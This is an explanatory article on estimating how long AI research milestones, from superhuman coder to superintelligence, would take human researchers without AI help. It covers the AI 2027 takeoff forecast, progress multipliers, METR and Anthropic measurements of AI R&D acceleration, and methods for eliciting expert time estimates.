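# Estimating how long AI research milestones would take human researchers alone

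## What a human-only time estimate is and what it is used for

A human-only time estimate is a forecast of how long a fixed group of human researchers would need to reach a milestone in artificial intelligence (AI) if they could not use AI to do or direct the research. Forecasters use these estimates to help predict when the milestone will be reached. People carried out past research with little help from AI, but AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, so the pace of past research is an unreliable guide to the future pace. One way to account for this is to estimate how many years the remaining work would take the researchers without AI, and separately how many times faster it will go with AI's help. Dividing the years by the speedup gives the calendar time needed.

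Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used this method in *Takeoff Forecast* to estimate how quickly AI might go from automating programming to surpassing people at everything, a transition the field calls "takeoff". Their forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario written as a story in which takeoff takes about a year. In rough terms, they first ask how long a company's staff would need to build an AI that can do the whole job of the best human researcher. The company already has an AI that can outdo its best programmer, but the staff may not use it for research. They must work by themselves, with the same number of researchers and the same supply of chips.

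Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated four years, with a range of one and a half to ten. They also gave a 15% chance that the answer is zero, because the AI programmer might already be that good a researcher when it is finished.

### The four milestones

The question starts from the superhuman coder (SC), an AI that does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and in many copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify that an AI company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time the company's top coder takes. Coding includes carrying out an experiment but not deciding which experiment is worth running.

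A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same thirtyfold advantages in speed and number as an SC. Much of what separates it from an SC is research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and research directions and at learning from results. Any SC will have some research taste. The 15% chance of zero time between the two milestones reflects the possibility that coding is the last skill developers automate, in which case both arrive together.

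The next milestone is the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. These leads are measured as ratios, so doubling a lead means squaring the ratio. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed a handful of current and former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the median reply was that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its researchers had the best colleague's taste instead of the median colleague's. Squaring that ratio implies that a SIAR would advance research about ten times as fast as an SAR.

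The definition of artificial superintelligence (ASI) applies the same measure to every cognitive task, not just AI research. In each field, an ASI is better than the best human professional by twice the gap between that professional and the median one.

These definitions are more demanding than the short names suggest. A commenter in *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion thread about the forecast, pointed out that each milestone depends on the AI's weakest relevant skill, so an SC has to beat every research engineer at every pure engineering task, including the one that is hardest for AI. When a commenter under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, an essay critical of the forecast, remarked that an SAR would have to beat humans at basically everything except vision, the essay's writer replied that they would never have guessed it. Two people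 can therefore give very different numbers of years because they have different machines in mind.

The table lists the human-only time for each gap between milestones. It also gives the progress multiplier for the AI that exists at the start of each gap. The multiplier is how many times faster AI software research goes with that AI's help than without it.

| Gap | Human-only time (median) | 80% interval | Progress multiplier at the start |
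|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years, with a separate 15% chance of zero | 1.5 to 10 years | 5 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 2.3 to 380 years | 25 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 2.4 to 1,000,000 years | 250 |

All the time estimates are software-only. They assume no growth in computing power, so every advance must come from better algorithms, data and training methods.

### Medians, percentiles and intervals

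A forecaster who answers "about four years" hasn't said how sure she is. She can show this with a probability distribution, which divides 100% probability among all the possible answers, and summarize it with percentiles. She thinks the true time has a 10% chance of falling below her 10th percentile and a 90% chance of falling below her 90th. Her 50th percentile, or median, is the time she thinks the truth is equally likely to fall below or above. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, leaving a 10% chance on each side.

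Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the gap from SC to SAR would be zero. If it isn't zero, their median forecast is 4 years, with a 10th percentile of 1.5 years and a 90th percentile of 10 years. Including the chance of zero lowers the median to about 3.4 years and the 10th percentile to zero.

The median is closer to the bottom of these intervals than to the top. For the gap from SAR to SIAR, it is 17 years above the bottom and 361 years below the top. Research can't take negative time, but it can always take longer. For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland represented this skew with a lognormal distribution, which has a long right tail.

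The upper end of the last interval, a million years, looks implausible as a prediction and is easier to read as a one-in-ten chance that these people, with these chips, would effectively never reach ASI. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the figure was probably too high, though they found it conceivable that progress would slow dramatically before ASI if nobody could add computing power.

Comparing only medians can also miss most of a disagreement. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each forecast when an AI able to replace a leading company's human software engineers would arrive. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, a little over two years apart. Their 90th percentiles, April 2030 and October 2070, were more than 40 years apart.

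These distributions come from expert elicitation, a structured way of turning a person's knowledge into a probability distribution, rather than from experiments. In the takeoff forecast, the experts were mostly its two authors, Kokotajlo and Lifland. Each chose some of the numbers, since they lacked the time to both estimate everything independently. They also asked professional forecasters from a company called FutureSearch for their own figures. For the gap from SC to SAR, they considered several ways the research might go and estimated a range of years for each. They then extrapolated to the later gaps, so the estimates of 19 and 95 years carry over any errors in the judgement behind the first gap and add new guesses. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement because there was too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

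### Why forecasters separate the work from the speedup

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland explained the method with rounded numbers from memory. Suppose humans alone would need three years to get from an SC to an SAR, and suppose an SC makes research go five times as fast. Then the step takes three fifths of a year, or about seven months. (The published calculation is a simulation, because the multiplier keeps rising as the AI improves along the way.)

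Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the human-only time and the AI speedup separately instead of guessing seven months directly. The two estimates draw on different knowledge. People have watched human researchers work on AI for decades, and can ask how long similar obstacles took to overcome. Nobody has comparable experience with research that AI runs, so for the speedup Kokotajlo and Lifland turned to narrower questions that working researchers can at least attempt, such as how much their progress would slow if they had a tenth of the computing power. An expert who guesses the final number of months directly must consider all this at once, and nobody can tell afterwards which part went wrong.

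Another reason is that research has diminishing returns. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each later one takes more effort. Lifland argues that the two numbers can be combined because both describe the same stage of this process: teams with and without AI help start from the same SC and have the same problems left to solve, so they differ only in speed.

The comparison is wrong if a forecaster applies the multiplier to the pace of an earlier period. Kokotajlo and Lifland made that mistake in a companion forecast of when an SC would arrive. They assumed that AI which doubles researchers' speed would double the growth rate of software efficiency for as long as it was in use, as though ideas never became harder to find. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) corrected this and also assumed less help from the AIs that precede an SC. Together, these changes made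 the expected arrival of an SC about two years later. The takeoff forecast avoided this error because its estimates were for human researchers at each milestone, not today.

Splitting the estimate also helps people find out what they disagree about. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* adds up the human-only medians and gets well over a century, though it concedes that adding medians is sloppy statistics. If an SC arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for ASI is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. The essay mainly objects to the enormous multipliers needed to fit a century of work into thirteen months. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that nobody speeds up limit the speed of the whole, so a multiplier of 250 is out of reach if AI cannot help with some part of research.

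The commenter in the *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument* thread answered that an SAR is by definition better than the best humans at any task that would otherwise hold research up, so a critic who expects such tasks to be stubborn should expect the SAR to take longer to build. On this view, the critic is disputing the human-only times. The essay's writer largely accepted the point about definitions and said that any remaining doubts might well concern the human-only estimates, especially those for the earlier stages. The disagreement had moved from a date to one column of the table, which is easier to argue about.

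The essay's other complaint, that the forecast combines many intuitive guesses, is harder to answer. Most of the guesses are in series, so the result deserves less trust than any single step. This problem is most serious for the gap from SIAR to ASI, where Lifland guessed the size of the jump relative to an earlier jump whose size was also a guess.

No one can check a human-only time directly, because a company that has an SC will use it rather than have its researchers work without it for four years. Even much smaller comparisons have become difficult. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP and worked at the AI evaluation group METR when they recorded the episode, said that METR could no longer really measure how much AI speeds up programmers, because no one wants to give up using it.

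The AI Futures Project replaced the method in December 2025 with a model that estimates the inputs to research instead of its duration. In the August 2026 interview, Lifland said the method's biggest weakness was that it is "kind of hard to know how to ask about the human-only years". The milestones are still in use. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used the newer model and simple extrapolations to forecast in November that an SAR would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

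## Defining research without AI help

Lifland found it hard to ask about human-only years partly because "without AI" can mean several things. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by comparing two versions of the leading AI company. One carries on as normal and uses its AI systems to help find better algorithms, while the other may not use them for that purpose. Neither version may add much computing power. The progress multiplier is the number of weeks without AI that would produce as much progress as one week with it.

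Dividing the human-only time by the multiplier makes sense only if both describe the same unaided researchers. An expert who assumes a growing staff for one and a constant staff for the other will get the wrong date, even if each estimate is reasonable by itself.

### What the rules hold fixed

The number of human researchers stays constant, because otherwise "four years" could mean very different amounts of work. Suppose the remaining research would take today's staff four years, and that only total effort matters. If the staff grew by half every year, they would finish in about 2.4 years. Research that would take today's staff nineteen years would take the growing staff a little over five, a larger proportional reduction because the growth has longer to compound.

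In their main text, Kokotajlo and Lifland hold the population of researchers fixed, but in an appendix on the multiplier they let the company's research staff keep growing as it has in the past. One way to reconcile the two assumptions is to use the past trend to project the staff's size when an SC arrives, and hold it constant from then on. An expert would need to know which version to imagine.

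The appendix also measures every company against the projected staff of OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in *AI 2027*. If it used each company's real staff instead, a company with very capable AI could sharply raise its multiplier without improving its AI by laying off most of its researchers, because the few who remained would get little done without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this the "least bad solution" they found, though it makes the multiplier describe any real company's situation less well.

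The estimate also assumes a constant supply of chips, so it covers only software progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of recent AI progress to growth in the computing power used for training, so letting that growth continue would roughly halve the human-only time. They left it out because they expected takeoff to be fast. Companies can use a better algorithm almost immediately, but they need much longer to produce better chips in quantity.

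A separate rule caps the largest training run at the amount of computation that went into the SC. Without this cap, a company with a fixed number of chips might reach the next milestone mainly by training for longer. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider the possibility that an SC lacks skills that take more computation to train than the SC itself did. Under the cap, the researchers would have to find a more efficient way to teach those skills. For the multiplier, the rules allow an increase of about 1% for trying out new algorithms, though Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that this may be too strict and that it is hard to set a precise limit.

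The rule about AI is the most awkward, because AI researchers study AI and so cannot give it up completely. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore allow AI to play a "static role". Researchers may train a model and experiment on it, use a model to write training data for another, or train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation). They may not use AI to choose experiments, write the code for them or improve the training process. Without these limits, the SC could do much of the research.

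It is unclear whether training data written by an SC counts as AI help. An SC can quickly write large amounts of expert code for a new model to learn from, so the unaided researchers benefit from its ability without asking it to do research. In the comments under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Lifland explained that he and Kokotajlo excluded this benefit from the multiplier to focus on research skills, but said he was unsure whether that was right. Yet their forecast treats an SC's ability to cheaply build richer training environments as a way it might speed research up, which implies that the unaided researchers can use training data an SC writes but not environments it designs.

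A definition of "without AI" also needs a cutoff date. The question that defines the multiplier excludes help from AI released after 2024, so researchers could still use the coding assistants of 2024. A survey of four researchers at leading companies, cited in the same comments, excluded AI released after 2022. In late 2024, their median estimate was that AI released after 2022 had made progress 1.15 times as fast. If so, four years of work with 2024's tools would take 4.6 years with those of 2022. The difference is small, but it would be much larger with a 2026 cutoff.

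The comparison may not work for very advanced AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI eventually to make discoveries that human civilization never could, just as people have made discoveries chimpanzees never could. Both the human-only time for such a discovery and the multiplier would be infinite, so dividing one by the other gives no date. They were not sure how to handle this.

### Two misreadings

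Steve Newman, who wrote *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, read the forecasts closely but misunderstood two of the definitions. One mistake concerned the companion forecast of when an SC would arrive, which gives some estimates in months of progress at the 2024 pace. These months include the effect of computing power, which was growing quickly in 2024, so they are not software-only. Newman treated them as the same unit as the later human-only times. He added up the median estimates for getting from success on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to an SC. He called the total "human-only, software-only", and it ranged from 30 to 75 months depending on the forecaster.

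Lifland corrected him, and Newman amended the essay. Lifland had also been confused at first. He thought Newman had used calendar time, and noticed the problem with computing power only after Newman explained where the numbers came from. If growth in computing power accounts for half of progress, 30 to 75 months at the 2024 pace equal 60 to 150 months of software-only work.

Newman's other mistake was thinking that the SAR had to be superhuman at what someone with the job title "AI researcher" does. Making a better model also involves collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and probably consulting experts in fields such as law. Newman expected AI to remain poor at some of this. He imagined 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work, with AI giving little help on ten of them. Those ten would make up at least 1% of the work, so the whole process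 could go at most 100 times as fast.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented that tasks like these cannot, by definition, hold an SAR back. In the same discussion, Lifland confirmed that he and Kokotajlo meant to include everything that researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to improve AI's research abilities. He was inclined to leave out work that other people do, which he thought was mainly data collection.

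Newman then withdrew his prediction that Amdahl's law would limit the speedup once AI reached each milestone. But he thought he might need to raise his human-only estimates. An AI that can do every part of the work is harder to build than one that can do a typical researcher's part, and people would have to build it without an SAR to help them. He still had trouble believing the very large multipliers.

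Greenblatt thought the published multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long, two errors that would partly cancel out. On balance, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

The exchange did not settle which activities the job includes. Newman knew of no serious attempt to list all the activities involved in AI research and development. One commenter suggested a list that ranged from choosing research questions to buying chips and managing data centers. Experts who include different activities from this list will be estimating the time to build machines that do different jobs.

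### Tasks, projects and whole fields

A length of time in a forecast of AI progress can refer to one person's task, a project or the work of a whole field. METR's time horizon refers to tasks. METR estimates how long a set of tasks takes skilled people, tests an AI system on them and fits a curve relating task length to the AI's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance. METR also takes an 80% horizon from the same curve, which is always much shorter, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. These figures are hours of human work, and the AI may take much less time.

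A project takes longer than a task and is less well defined. A researcher who spends six months on a project has to decide what to try, wait for experiments to finish and abandon approaches that fail. Much of that work is unnecessary when an evaluator provides clear instructions and a known way to score the result.

A human-only time is the calendar time that a whole company or field would need to reach a milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland projected that in 2027 OpenBrain could run the equivalent of about 50,000 AI agents, or 30 for each human researcher, which implies about 1,700 researchers. If each researcher works 2,000 hours a year, together they would work more than 13 million hours in four years.

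Simple multiplication is not enough to convert between these measures. Some research steps depend on the results of others, so extra people cannot do everything at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that having 30 times as many researchers would only triple a company's progress, in a scenario where all of them already worked 30 times as fast. Similarly, the time saved by an AI that can do month-long tasks depends on how much of a field's work consists of such tasks and on what holds up the rest.

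The time a project takes is easily confused with years of progress in a field. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* introduces a pilot study by observing that AI may match people at research projects lasting months, and then that automating research could compress many years of progress into months. The project's months are the working time of one person or team, while the years of progress are the output of everyone in the field. Converting one into the other requires a model of how research works.

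### The disappearing baseline

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so watching their researchers no longer shows how fast people work without it, but their output can still be compared with output from earlier years. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate the effect on research, of which coding is only a part. He assumed that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, and each of the economic models he used then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Another limitation is that the people working without AI did so years earlier, on different problems.

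An experiment can compare work with and without AI at the same time. After a trial in early 2025, METR began a larger one that August with 57 experienced programmers. They submitted more than 800 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. METR (2026) announced in February that the results were unreliable, mainly because more programmers were declining to take part to avoid working without AI.

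Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another did not complete any of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Programmers who did something else while an AI agent worked found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

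In the raw data, the ten programmers who had returned from the earlier trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true effect is probably larger, because the missing people and tasks are the ones AI was likely to help most. This gap is especially serious for forecasts of AI research, since staff at leading AI companies are probably among the heaviest users of AI.

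METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and experiments in which everyone gets the same tasks. These might restore a baseline without AI help for individual tasks, though not for a whole research program.

Researchers can ask people how much slower they would be without AI, but the answers may be wrong. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported smaller benefits from AI than any other group. METR suspects that the staff had in mind earlier evidence that people misjudge those benefits. The same month, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's internal survey about model use provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its reasons included the small sample, Anthropic's framing of the survey and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath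 and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for tracking how far companies have automated AI research. It argues that existing data, mostly from tests of what AI can do, may not reflect real use.

Another approach is to compare a company's progress with its earlier progress. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

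Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes this factor of two as a comparison with a year earlier, when many programmers already used AI agents. The factor is therefore not a progress multiplier, which would compare Anthropic's current pace with that of the same researchers working on the same problems without AI.

Experts who estimate human-only times have the same difficulty. They must remember or imagine what research was like without AI, and people who joined the field recently may have little to remember. They must also judge how well today's researchers would work without tools they now rely on. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow new recruits time to adapt to the company, but it is less clear whether existing staff would get time to relearn how to work without AI.

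### Safety thresholds in years of past progress

Anthropic uses a similar comparison in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy recommends stronger precautions when AI can replace the company's researchers or dramatically accelerates AI progress. Version 3.0, from February 2026, described the second case as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers were unsure whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which does not necessarily double progress. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress.

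Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) removed the dates and instead compared progress with the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". Unlike the takeoff forecast, this comparison includes growth in computing power. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms both triple in a year, so combined growth is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for 81-fold growth.

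If computing power still only triples, software must provide the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three years of software progress at the old rate. Doubling overall progress would therefore take a progress multiplier of 3, as Kokotajlo and Lifland define it. Treating the two measures as the same would underestimate how much AI has to speed up software research to cross Anthropic's threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still defines the threshold as two years of baseline progress in one year. But the pace must now also be double the fastest that Anthropic observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. Suppose that ideas have become so hard to find that progress without AI would fall to half its old rate, and that AI brings it back up to the old rate. Progress is then twice what it would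 be without AI, which could have been enough under the April wording but is not under the July wording, because progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic reasoned that AI might continue to only offset the slowdown, while the threshold should identify the start of dramatic self-improvement.

Anthropic can look up how fast AI improved in the past, but it has to estimate how fast AI would be improving now without AI's help. It acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Outside reviewers may also disagree with the company about whether its models have crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

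## How to ask an expert for a length of time

A forecaster who has settled the rules for research without AI still has to turn an expert's judgement into percentiles, and asking "How long will it take?" does not provide them. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a review of 20 surveys about when AI will match people, includes three that asked for a date without mentioning probability. The answers are ambiguous because some respondents may have given the date they thought most likely, and others a date with an even chance of being too early or too late.

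### Four question formats

In the fixed-probabilities format, the interviewer names several probabilities and the expert gives a time for each. The interviewer might ask, "After how many years would there be a 10% chance that the researchers have finished?" and then repeat the question for 50% and 90%. An expert who answers 1.5, 4 and 10 years has directly given a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years.

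In the fixed-years format, the interviewer instead asks for the chance that the researchers finish within two, five and ten years. The same expert might answer 20%, 60% and 90%. Answers in either format are points on a curve that shows the chance of finishing by each possible time, and a perfectly consistent expert's answers would all fall on the same curve.

Each format suits some beliefs better than others. An expert who thinks there is a 30% chance that the researchers will never succeed can't give a 90th percentile, but can easily say that the chance of success within a century is 65%. But an interviewer who fixes the years has to choose them, and the choice hints at what answer to expect. If the years are too far apart, the answers also reveal little about the expert's median, as when the median is four years and the interviewer asks about 10, 20 and 50 years.

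In successive halving, the interviewer asks the expert to split ranges of time into equally likely parts, without using percentages or preset years. The interviewer first asks for a time that the researchers are as likely to beat as to exceed. If the expert says four years, the interviewer then says, "Imagine you learn that they took less than four years. What time would split that range into two equally likely parts?" The expert says two and a half. Asked the same question about times above four years, the expert says six and a half. The expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are therefore two and a half, four, and six and a half years. Halving the outer parts again would give the 12.5th and 87.5th percentiles, which are close to the ends of an 80% interval.

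The expert only ever has to judge whether two possibilities are equally likely, which she can do by asking herself which she would rather bet on. But every later answer depends on the first, and people who start from a central figure tend not to move far enough from it.

Project planners often use a three-point estimate. The best-known version is PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, which the US Navy developed in the late 1950s for its Polaris missile program. The expert gives an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b*. The planner then calculates:

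- mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6
- standard deviation = (*b* − *a*) / 6

Answers of 1, 3 and 11 years give a mean of 4 years and a standard deviation of about 1.7.

PERT is a poor fit for human-only times because the most likely time is not the median. If a lognormal distribution has an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10 years, its median is about 3.9 years, but its most likely value is about 2.2 years. A forecaster who treated the most likely time as the median would underestimate the median by more than 40%. "Pessimistic" is also vague unless the planner attaches a probability to it, because one expert may mean a one-in-ten case and another a one-in-a-hundred case. The usual formula also treats the pessimistic time, *b*, as the longest possible time, so it can't represent a heavy tail.

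### What formal protocols add

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, is a protocol that also covers what happens before and after the question. A facilitator trains the experts on practice questions and gives them all the same summary of the evidence. Each expert then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median, and usually quartiles after that. Setting the limits first makes it harder to settle on a central figure and add a little on each side. The facilitator shows everyone the resulting curves, and the experts explain their differences. They then agree on a distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after listening to them.

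In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate and the probability that the truth lies between the first two. The experts see one another's answers without names, discuss them and then privately answer again. They do not have to agree. Because they choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level. Suppose an expert's best estimate is four years and she is 60% sure that the answer lies between two and eight. To get an 80% interval, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each bound by 80/60, which gives 1.3 to 9.3 years.

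The mathematician Roger Cooke added test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. Experts typically give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question, so if an expert is well calibrated, about two of 20 true answers should fall outside the expert's ranges. An expert with ten outside is overconfident. Analysts can give more weight to experts who score well.

Test questions about human-only times would probably have to concern past research, such as the number of years between two published results. Experienced researchers may remember the dates, which would spoil the test. Even a good score would be only indirect evidence that an expert can estimate the time from an SC to an SAR, since nobody has observed it.

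### How much the wording matters

The best evidence on wording comes from surveys that put different versions of a question to random groups. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran one in October 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They contacted everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 in any of six leading AI conferences and journals. They offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and 2,778 people (15%) replied.

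Respondents to one question estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast from 1,714 usable answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Respondents to another question estimated when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply, and the forecast from 774 answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

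The forecast dates for machines doing every task and every occupation were 69 years apart, and the gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. This is surprising because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap exists. They note that before answering the occupations question, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them think of particular obstacles.

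Another possible explanation is that some survey respondents misread the occupations question. The question's instructions told people to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, but the label "full automation of labor" suggests deployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, mistakenly describes the question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, and human researchers directed and checked it.

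The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one format for the whole survey. For the tasks question, the 50% date was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities group and 34 in the fixed-years group.

This gap also appears in the raw answers, tabulated in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), so it does not come from fitting curves to them. When the survey supplied probabilities and asked for years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. When it supplied years and asked for probabilities, the median answer for 20 years was only 30%, and the median did not reach 50% until 40 years. For retail salespeople, the median date for a 50% chance was 2043 in one group, while about 85% of the answers in the other group were earlier than that.

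The two formats also differ in how they handle people who doubt that an event will ever happen. Grace and colleagues recorded answers such as "never" and "infinity" as 100 million years. In Adamczewski's table, the median answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation is 70 years, while the mean is about 784,000 years.

Nobody has established which format is more accurate. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) found the same effect in the 2016 survey, as reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature, so they averaged the results from the two formats. If a similar factor of two applied to human-only times, the estimate of four years from SC to SAR could have been eight with a different question. The effect might be smaller for shorter periods or for experts who have thought longer about the subject, but that would need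 testing.

The 2016 survey also contained a contradiction that bears directly on the SAR. Respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected machines to beat people at every task in 30 years, but those in this group who answered about AI researchers expected that job to take 109 years to automate. The corresponding figures for North America were 74 and 124 years. AI research is one of the tasks people do, so automating it cannot take longer than automating all of them. A forecaster could get very different dates for automated AI research from the same field, depending on the question asked.

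### More recent surveys

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group ran another wave of its survey in 2024, with results "coming soon". In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. The institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

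The institute used separate questions to ask whether AGI would arrive and when. It first asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen if it did. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

This avoids the problem of people who have no 90th percentile, but it makes the main result easy to misread. The 2050 date applies only if the panel agrees before 2100. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, the overall 50% date falls in the late 2050s. The question is also about when other panelists will agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it first exists.

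### Asking about the past instead

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, tried to avoid asking for predictions by asking experts about past progress. In 2012 he began asking people with about 20 years in a subfield what fraction of the distance to human-level ability the subfield had covered in that time. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he reports that he and several others at a conference on probability in AI put the figure at 5% to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration.

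If a field covers 5% of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years, the whole distance takes 400 years at that pace, so 380 remain. If it covers 10%, 180 remain. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

Hanson kept collecting answers until 2017. In the table in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), estimates of progress toward human level range from less than 0.5%, for explanations that people can understand, to 20%, for natural language processing. Two experts said that AI had already passed human level at constraint satisfaction, which means finding solutions that obey a set of rules. Hanson asked people to judge each field as they had conceived it 20 years earlier, because fields defined in hindsight are likely to be ones that went well.

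AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculates a median of 372 years from 2020 for Hanson's group of about 15 people. The 2016 survey repeated the exercise with machine learning researchers. They considered where their area was when they started, where it was now and where it would need to be for roughly human-level ability, then estimated what fraction of the distance it had covered. The median from 107 answers was 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of Hanson's figure and exactly what people said when asked directly for a date.

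Experience explains part of the difference. Hanson had asked veterans, but most people in the 2016 survey were newer to the field. Answers from those with less than ten years in their area implied 24 more years, compared with 86 for those with at least ten and 142 for those with at least twenty. The last group had only eight people, so its figure is very uncertain.

AI Impacts offers two explanations for this pattern. Progress may have sped up, so that newcomers had seen mostly the fast part, or newcomers may have overrated the progress they had seen. Of the 2016 respondents, 67% said progress was accelerating, compared with 44% of those in Hanson's group who answered that question. The two groups also came from different fields, and Hanson's group included fields, such as analogical reasoning, that the 2016 survey did not cover.

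Arithmetic may also have contributed, because a small change in the percentage can greatly change the implied time. If someone with five years in a field says it has come 10% of the way in that time, she implies another 45 years, whereas 5% would imply another 95. At the pace Hanson's colleagues described, five years would cover only 1% or 2% of the distance, and few people can tell 2% from 5% by feel.

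In the 2023 survey, the median extrapolation was 19 years. Grace and colleagues note that this figure ignores the acceleration most respondents reported, so it should tend to be too long.

Asking about the past has an advantage because researchers have seen it. AI Impacts argues that it should also reduce people's optimism about their own projects. But nobody measures distance to human-level ability in percentages, so experts still have to guess the percentage, and their guess has a large effect on the result.

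### Expected dates are not human-only times

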